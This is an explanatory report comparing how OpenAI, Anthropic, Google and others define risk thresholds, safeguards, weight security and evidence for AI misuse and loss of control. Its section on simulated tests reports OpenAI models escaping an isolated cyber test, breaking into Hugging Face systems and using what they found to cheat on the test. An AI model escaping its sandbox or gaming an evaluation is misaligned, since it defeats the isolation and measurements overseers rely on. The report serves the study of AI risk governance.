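The case for dropping persuasion is weaker for the kind of model OpenAI described at the top of its 2023 persuasion scale. If a system could talk almost anyone into anything, the harm could easily be severe, and monitoring after release might come too late. OpenAI didn't argue that such a system is implausible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised the change under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It". OpenAI still treats persuasion as a component of other dangers. For example, its definition of long-range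 autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access or information. But its framework sets no level at which persuasive ability alone would require action.

A year later the risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's legal framework, which defines it as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The new name puts more emphasis on what people do with a model than on how convincing it is. The EU Code gave OpenAI a reason to restore the column, but OpenAI still hasn't filled in any capability levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and, much as it did in 2025, thinks that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

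Google shows that a developer can at least define a dangerous level of persuasion. Its critical level describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, to the point where severe harm becomes more likely. It's hard to say how anyone would test whether severe harm had become more likely, which supports OpenAI's doubts about measurement. Even so, testers can improve a rough definition, and OpenAI could have put persuasion on its research list for that purpose.

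### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed the risk categories as well as the levels. It divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel, added sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and removed the category for radiological and nuclear weapons. It also deleted the policy's references to cyber operations, though Williams and Freund point out that cyber had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment".

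Anthropic did not explain these removals in the new policy. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have concluded that the risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, which fits its very high bar for a catastrophe. This is easy to accept for radiological weapons, whose damage would probably be local. Nuclear weapons are destructive enough to cause a catastrophe, so the argument for removing them would have to be that AI adds too little to the chance of an attack.

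Anthropic was still assessing these risks under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced shortly before California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework has tiers for evaluating models on cyber offence, all four CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic describes its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. On misuse, the policy covers less than the compliance framework.

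Cyber is the hardest domain to justify leaving out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left cyber out of the core threat models in its August 2026 assessment. He understood the argument that cyber attacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had asked governments to require tests for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It chose these because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term.

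The two positions are technically consistent, because the proposal to governments uses a definition of catastrophe in line with California's, with a much lower threshold than the one in Anthropic's own policy. Mowshowitz's argument is still more convincing, because readers will expect the company's main public assessment to cover any risk serious enough for mandatory testing.

### Columns that aren't misuse

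Loss of control and the automation of AI research are not misuse domains, because neither requires anyone to intend harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Automated AI research is a capability that a company may want and use legitimately, but it could make progress too fast for anyone to oversee and bring other dangerous capabilities sooner.

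Developers put these risks beside misuse because they manage both in much the same way. They test a model for a dangerous capability, compare the result with a threshold and decide what protections the model needs. Some of the protections are also the same. For instance, securing a model's weights protects them from theft and makes it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company. The law is another reason, since the EU Code lists loss of control alongside three kinds of misuse.

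Safeguards such as account checks and refusals can stop a malicious customer, but they do little about a model that causes trouble while working for its own developer. For this reason, Google puts machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, in a separate part of its framework, under which it must consider high-risk uses inside the company as well as public releases. OpenAI similarly distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model.

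These columns overlap somewhat with misuse. A hostile government could steal a model that automates research and use it to develop weapons, and Anthropic's automated-research threshold covers weapons development, among other fields. Still, anyone comparing models for misuse should set these columns aside.

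## What a cell states and what it triggers

A complete cell specifies four things: whom the model helps, what other resources its help is compared with, what task it helps with, and how much harm could follow. Leaving one out can make a cell almost impossible to apply. For example, "significant help with biological weapons" could describe a model that saves a leading expert an afternoon of reading or one that guides a beginner through an entire project.

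### One cell in three documents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a cell for a model that helps non-specialists cause chemical or biological harm. The table splits each cell's wording into the four parts.

| Part | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
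| Compared with what | "Meaningful" help beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Significantly" helps; no baseline stated | "Uplift" over a baseline without generative AI |
| To do what | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and deploy them | Carry out "reference scenarios" for CBRN threats |
| How much harm | No amount in the cell itself | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

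OpenAI and Anthropic define the person by training, while Google defines them by resources. Training and resources often go together, but a rich group with only basic training fits OpenAI's cell better than Google's, and the reverse is true of a trained microbiologist with no money.

The task in OpenAI's cell also ends earlier, when the novice has created the threat, while the task in Anthropic's ends when someone has deployed the weapon. A model that helped with creation but not with anything afterwards would meet OpenAI's definition and could fall short of Anthropic's, so OpenAI's cell is more cautious in this respect.

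Google's phrase "expected harm" combines the size of a harm with its probability. A model can therefore increase expected harm by making an existing kind of attack more likely to succeed, even if it makes nothing new possible. OpenAI puts a similar idea next to its cell rather than in it, listing the associated danger as a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups.

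None of the three companies gives a number for how much help is enough. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a test task from 1% to 3%. The chance has tripled, but 97 novices in 100 still fail, so a reader could reasonably argue that the help was or wasn't "meaningful". OpenAI adds examples to the matching tier of its legal framework. They describe detailed, accurate information that resembles a conversation with a specialist and that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals. These examples narrow the meaning a little, but applying them still requires judgement.

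METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template for companies that follow the EU Code, tries to solve this problem by comparing new models with existing ones. Its cell covers expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with weapons able to kill more than 100 people. It presumes that a new model has reached the cell if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all taken precautions in case their models had reached similar thresholds. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift, would override the presumption. Companies can apply this rule quickly, but they inherit any mistakes those three developers made.

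### A model no better than its rivals

The choice of baseline matters most for a model that adds a lot to the tools of 2021 but nothing to models that rival developers have already released. Suppose researchers give novices a harmless task as a stand-in for the dangerous one, and 10% succeed with the tools of 2021, 40% with a rival developer's public model, and 40% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points against the fixed 2021 baseline and zero against the moving baseline, which includes the rival's model.

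OpenAI's wording puts this model in the High cell if 30 points counts as meaningful. Google's wording probably does the same, because its baseline excludes all generative AI, including the rival's. Anthropic's cell doesn't specify a baseline, so readers have to supply one. Its cell for novel weapons does specify one, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The test is whether a team could do without the rare experts it would need in that world.

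Other policies compare a model against a baseline that can change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Meta's commitment to stop development applies to models that "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The commitment would therefore not cover a model that only matches a public rival. They also quote a 2025 Anthropic standard that measured an attacker's ability "relative to other available tools". That wording leaves open whether rival models count as tools.

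A moving baseline can miss a large change that happens in small steps. If five releases in a row each raised novices' success rate by 6 points over the best model then available, every developer could fairly report a small uplift, yet together the releases would have taken the rate from 10% to 40%. A fixed baseline would show the full increase, but eventually every strong model would end up in the cell, and the label would no longer indicate what one more release would change.

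The two fixed baselines also differ slightly. OpenAI's is limited to tools as they were in 2021, while Google's excludes only generative AI, so it can rise as databases and ordinary scientific software improve. Both become harder to recreate each year because testers need people to work without AI, which search engines now routinely include.

A rival's model that is "already released" may still refuse dangerous requests. If its safeguards work, attackers can't get its help, and a new model without safeguards adds the full 30 points for them. It is therefore more useful to compare the new model with the help attackers can actually get. Google accounts for this when it decides on a release by asking whether another public model is at the same level and has less effective protections.

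### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which kind of risk an analyst reports. Absolute risk is what the model adds to a world with no such AI, while marginal risk is what it adds to a world that already has rival models. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, and an analyst can calculate it in absolute or marginal terms.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 without generative AI, and a rival's unprotected model has raised it to 3 in 1,000. The new model is equally capable, but its developer's safeguards would prevent 90% of the misuse. These invented figures give the following results.

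| Comparison | New model without safeguards | New model with safeguards (residual risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: no other generative AI exists | 2 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 |
| Marginal: the rival's model is already public | About zero | About zero |

In the bottom row, the newcomer's safeguards appear to make little difference, because an attacker who meets a refusal can use the rival's model instead. If the rival fixes its safeguards next month, the unprotected newcomer's marginal risk rises to nearly 2 in 1,000, although the newcomer itself has not changed. Marginal risk is therefore a fair guide to a release's effect today, but a poor basis for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

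Companies use these terms differently. Google calls the danger before safeguards "inherent" risk. Anthropic calls the risk that remains after its own safeguards "absolute" risk (the top right-hand figure in the table). Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited because of other developers' models.

OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines in their biological cells but consider rivals when they decide how to respond. The model in the example therefore enters the cell at both companies, but either could still conclude that the model needs lighter protection than the cell normally requires.

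### What entering a cell sets off

A cell matters in practice because of the duties attached to it. The table lists the main duties but does not cover how a company decides that a model has entered the cell.

| Cell | Safeguards | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Protection against misuse before external release | OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | OpenAI's High standard |
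| OpenAI, Critical in any domain | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Unspecified in 2025 |
| Google, CBRN tracked level | Assessment of residual risk before external release | No recommended level |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | The same, supplemented by a safety case | Security level 2+ |
| METR's template, CBRN | Identity checks, monitoring, refusals and filters before external release | RAND security level 3 before development |

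OpenAI describes three ways it could argue that its misuse safeguards are good enough. It could argue that the model refuses so reliably that attackers can't get dangerous help from it, that monitoring catches attackers before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. METR suggests a more concrete test for biology, in which thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards should fail to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past them in general).

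None of this helps if someone steals the weights, because a thief can strip out the refusals and run the model without monitoring. Several companies describe their protection against theft with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google recommends level 2+ for all three of its misuse domains. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. METR's template specifies level 3, which it describes as stopping most malicious attackers. According to Williams and Freund, level 4 would protect against theft by states.

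Google defends its lower security level by arguing that the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be good at stealing models. That is probably true, but the argument is weaker if a skilled thief publishes the weights, since beginners could then download them, and Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging. Google also follows the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists, so two companies that claim the same level may have quite different protections.

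OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model but didn't specify them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, identified the response to Critical capabilities as an important gap in the framework.

OpenAI had to fill this gap in August 2026, when it determined that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which also followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also required its strictest isolation for all work with Astra and began to monitor every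 use of the model with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

These measures were expensive, which suggests that the Critical label did constrain OpenAI. They were still narrower than the instruction to halt further development, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and allowed some work on Astra under the new security rules. OpenAI could reply that the new rules were the missing safeguards, but it wrote them after the model had arrived and planned to add them to its framework later.

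Someone also has to approve the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with oversight from a board committee, and can do so without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who is accountable.

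### Anthropic's separate plans for itself and the industry

Until 2026, Anthropic tied its thresholds to a promise about its own conduct. In May 2025, it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy. For each threshold, one column lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic treats the industry column as a goal, and says it can't commit to taking those steps alone.

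For non-novel weapons, the two columns are similar. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. The standard in the industry column is a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

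For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plans fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. For the industry, it recommends protection that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably at around RAND's level 4. Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet this standard, so it could release a model in this cell with weaker protection than it believes the industry needs to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

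Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

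Williams and Freund also give arguments against the change. A broken promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending a release won't have the same effect. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

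On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep, and they already doubted that it would ever pause. Their argument is a good criticism of the old policy but only a partial defence of the new one because, as they note, Anthropic could have added easy commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level.

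Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. A model that reached only the novel-weapons cell would trigger neither. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it does not commit to one.

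### Clauses that depend on competitors

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed looser restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version extended this exception to cases where any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such cases it would also press the US government to act.

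Under the current policy, Anthropic can argue that a release adds little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If it relies partly on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

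OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in a domain if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google has fewer conditions. It considers rivals' models, among other factors, when assessing residual risk, and may lower its recommended security level if similar public models have weaker security.

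A sensible reason for such clauses is that safeguards hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a model refuses, and add little safety if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. METR's template applies this idea narrowly. Its security requirements for weights don't apply to a model that is inferior to one people can already download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model.

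Stelling and colleagues object that clauses about marginal risk tie standards to what the industry does instead of to how dangerous the models are, and could let all companies weaken their standards together. OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the other developer reduces this problem. If two companies both followed it, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because the more careful one could lower its standards only to just above the other's. The rule still lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can lower their standards.

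These clauses also require information that companies rarely have. A developer can test a competitor's public model, but it can't easily see how well the competitor monitors its users or protects its weights. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is therefore hard to meet if the company applies it strictly. Google doesn't set a comparable standard of proof, so it can invoke its clause more easily, even without good grounds.

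### European and Californian rules

Governments have begun to require safety frameworks, though companies still write most of the cells. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

METR's template shows how a company might meet those criteria. The company defines tiers of model capability for each systemic risk it selects, describes the safeguards each tier needs, explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and estimates when its models will reach higher tiers. At least one tier must be one that the company's current models haven't reached. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's particular definitions, so two companies can define their cells differently and both comply.

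OpenAI's legal framework stops at Tier 3. In cybersecurity, that tier closely matches the Critical level, which OpenAI assigned to both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in its November 2026 system card. If METR has read the Code correctly, the rule about a higher tier means OpenAI now needs to describe a fourth tier.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, which lets it treat its voluntary policy as a statement of plans and goals.

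Under its own legal framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the residual risk is above an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, including the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. These could include a competitor's release or a new way to defeat safeguards.

Documents of this kind name very different amounts of harm.

| Document | Harm it names |
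|---|---|
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| METR's template, CBRN tier | Weapons capable of causing more than 100 deaths |
| xAI, framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

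OpenAI defines its High level and its CBRN Tier 2 in the same words, although the two documents start from very different amounts of harm. An attack that killed 200 people would be well above the legal figure and well below the voluntary one, but a tester would look for the same ability under either cell. The figures help determine which risks a framework covers, but they don't specify how capable a model has to be, and none of them comes with a probability.

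### How outside reviewers score the thresholds

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the published frameworks commit companies to. Their organisation, SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is in charge. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording like "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed every score for consistency.

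Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Several results concern how precisely cells are defined and what duties are attached to them.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Describes capability thresholds in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest, at 50%; Google scored 25% |
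| Gives capability thresholds as numbers | Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less |
| Sets numerical targets for misuse safeguards | Nobody scored above 10% |
| Justifies that its safeguards keep risk within its limits | Google scored highest, at 50% |
| Commits to stop if safeguards fall short | Four companies scored 50%; the other eight scored 25% or less |

Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as an example of a vague threshold. OpenAI was more specific about AI self-improvement, where one way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep up that speed for several months. A numerical target for safeguards might be that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. No company had published such a target or stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

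The history of xAI's policy shows why a company might avoid precision. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and its final framework, published in August, omitted them. It would have been much harder to show that Grok 4 exceeded a vaguer threshold.

A company earns points for having a commitment, even a badly designed one, so a developer could set a precise threshold far too high and still score well. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the technology company G42, which came third with 24%.

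The results are also becoming outdated, because the Anthropic score is for its May 2025 policy, which had the old pause commitment, and Google has since added its tracked levels. Rankings depend on what reviewers count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the written framework, gave Meta 5% and Google 20%. The finding that thresholds are vague across the industry is more reliable than the companies' ranking.

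### Capability or expected harm

Some of this vagueness comes from describing capabilities when the real concern is harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with alternatives such as explicit limits on risk, for example an acceptable chance of a given number of deaths. Risk limits are closest to what people care about, and aviation regulators use them, but those regulators have decades of accident data that AI developers lack. The Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise.

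*Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), reports on a workshop in Oxford where people from government, industry, universities and civil society worked towards a common standard. The participants were less satisfied with the compromise. Their tiers would classify a system by the harm it can be expected to cause, taking into account who might misuse it and how easily they could get past its safeguards. The memo recommends numerical estimates where possible, representative scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and capability alone only when scenarios don't work either.

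Workshop participants thought cybersecurity was a good place to start, because attacks are frequent, reporting systems already exist, and small harms will probably appear before large ones. There is far less data on biological attacks, so a number for them would rest heavily on expert guesses. It could look more precise than a well-written description but be less informative.

The memo also recommends that developers classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and allow a larger margin for measurement error when the stakes are higher. It reports a consensus that the current mix of company, government and outside oversight is probably not the best one. Three of the memo's authors also worked on the SaferAI scores, so the two sources are not fully independent.

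Participants wanted the benefits of AI to count in principle, but nobody had a good way to weigh a possible medical breakthrough against a possible attack. The memo therefore advises focusing on harm until the measurements improve. Anthropic's Risk Reports nevertheless have to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

The workshop left open how strictly a tier should dictate safeguards. Under a "risk budget", a developer could choose any combination of safeguards that reduced expected harm to an acceptable level, which would reward companies for finding cheaper protections. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think mandates may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. The SaferAI scores strengthen the case for mandates for now, because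 a risk budget needs numbers that no company had published. Under either approach, the memo argues that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies currently make that decision each time they write a cell.

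## How cells are filled with evidence

To place a model in a cell, a developer has to find out what the model can do and then judge what that would mean for a real attacker. In its legal framework, OpenAI lists its sources of evidence as tests of the model, outside research, expert advice, experience with models already in use, and investigations of serious incidents. It then makes a "holistic judgment", so no single result decides the rating.

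*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a good standard for judging such evidence. An evaluation should specify the harmful outcome, who is trying to cause it, and what resources they already have. It should then identify which obstacle the model reduces, by how much, and which obstacles remain. Most tests cover only some of these points.

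### Tests of the model alone

Question sets are the easiest kind of evidence to gather. Testers ask a model questions about virology or network security, for example, and compare its score with those of experts and earlier models. A model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to guide anyone through a project in it, so a very low score is informative. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it can solve a messy practical problem or that a beginner could use its answers.

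METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. Under it, a company can consider its model safe from catastrophic misuse without more thorough testing if the model meets certain conditions. One condition is that the model scores substantially lower on low-cost benchmarks than human experts and the leading models of early 2024.

Simulated tasks come closer to real work because the model has to use tools to carry out a series of steps. In cybersecurity, a common format is "capture the flag", in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scores can rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and another scored 76% that November.

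A good result on a simulation shows that the model can link steps together, but the simulation leaves out some real-world difficulties. A practice network may have no staff watching for intruders, and a computer simulation of laboratory work has no contaminated samples. CSIS points out that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

More realistic tests can also be dangerous. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cyber test, broke into systems at Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score from such a run is weak evidence of how well the models can do the assigned task, although the escape is strong evidence of hacking ability. In a notice about outside cyber tests, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its testing partners had also found model activity beyond the intended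 boundaries. Testers therefore need stronger isolation as models improve, but isolation makes tests less realistic.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the most dangerous performance they can from a model. They can follow up a promising answer or change their approach, which a fixed test doesn't allow. A single success proves that the model can do the task with a skilled person directing it, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because another team might have succeeded with more time or a better idea.

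Specialists who red-team a model notice when it makes a mistake and ask it to try again, while a beginner may follow the bad advice. Red-teaming is therefore better evidence for cells that describe help to experts, or a model working mostly by itself, than for the novice cells in biology.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task, and compare success rates. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model and not to the participants' skill.

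In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. If the groups were about equal in size, that is about four people compared with five. With so few successes, the trial found no significant benefit from AI but couldn't exclude a moderately large one. The result also applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. For example, the researchers supplied all the materials, so the trial provided no evidence about whether AI helps people obtain them.

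Some trials aren't possible. For example, nobody can ask a government's best hackers to attack real espionage targets with and without a chatbot. Trials also can't measure the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet, which is a problem for developers who need to plan safeguards in advance.

### What experts can estimate

Experts can estimate what experiments can't measure, including the chance that a capability will lead to real harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm. These estimates can help a developer choose the columns of its grid, but they don't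 help it rate a model, because they aren't tied to particular capability levels.

Conditional estimates are more useful because they can at least connect a test result with a change in risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

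Researchers can rarely check such estimates, but the Active Site trial let them check some related ones. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
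|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help, and the virologists' predicted success rates were the furthest off, despite their knowledge of laboratory work. Perhaps people with years of practice forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and this was only one trial.

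The forecasters' views on the larger danger hardly changed. Their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% before the results to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The small change may be reasonable, since a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about 2028, but it suggests that the estimates depended mostly on things the trial didn't measure.

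The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The middle half of their first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably when they answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts, but closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

### Records of real misuse

Records of actual attacks are the only evidence of how attackers use AI outside tests. Developers collect them by monitoring their own users, and police forces and security companies add other cases. A clear case can confirm that a model helps attackers in practice, but only after the harm has begun, which is too late to inform the decision about whether to release that model.

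The records are also patchy, even in cybersecurity, where attacks are common. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) explain that attackers publish very little and usually mention only their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never detected. Sources give widely different figures for the same statistic.

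A lack of recorded misuse is hard to interpret. The model might not be useful to attackers, its safeguards might be working, attackers might be slow to adopt it, or they might be using it without anyone noticing.

### A quantitative model of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues, a group that includes several SaferAI researchers, tried to combine several of these kinds of evidence into an estimate of harm. They modelled nine types of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the expected damage in dollars per year:

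expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They also broke the probability of success into steps. The model assumes that an attack succeeds only if every included step does, so it multiplies the probability of each step, given that the previous one succeeded. For a three-step attack:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given step 2)

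The researchers first estimated these quantities for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. They used case studies and data from government agencies, police, the media and security companies, and an expert reviewed each baseline.

To connect AI test scores to changes in the baseline, they then took two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 cybersecurity tasks, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

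The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

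Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the ranges each real or simulated expert gave and multiplied them together. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still with an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

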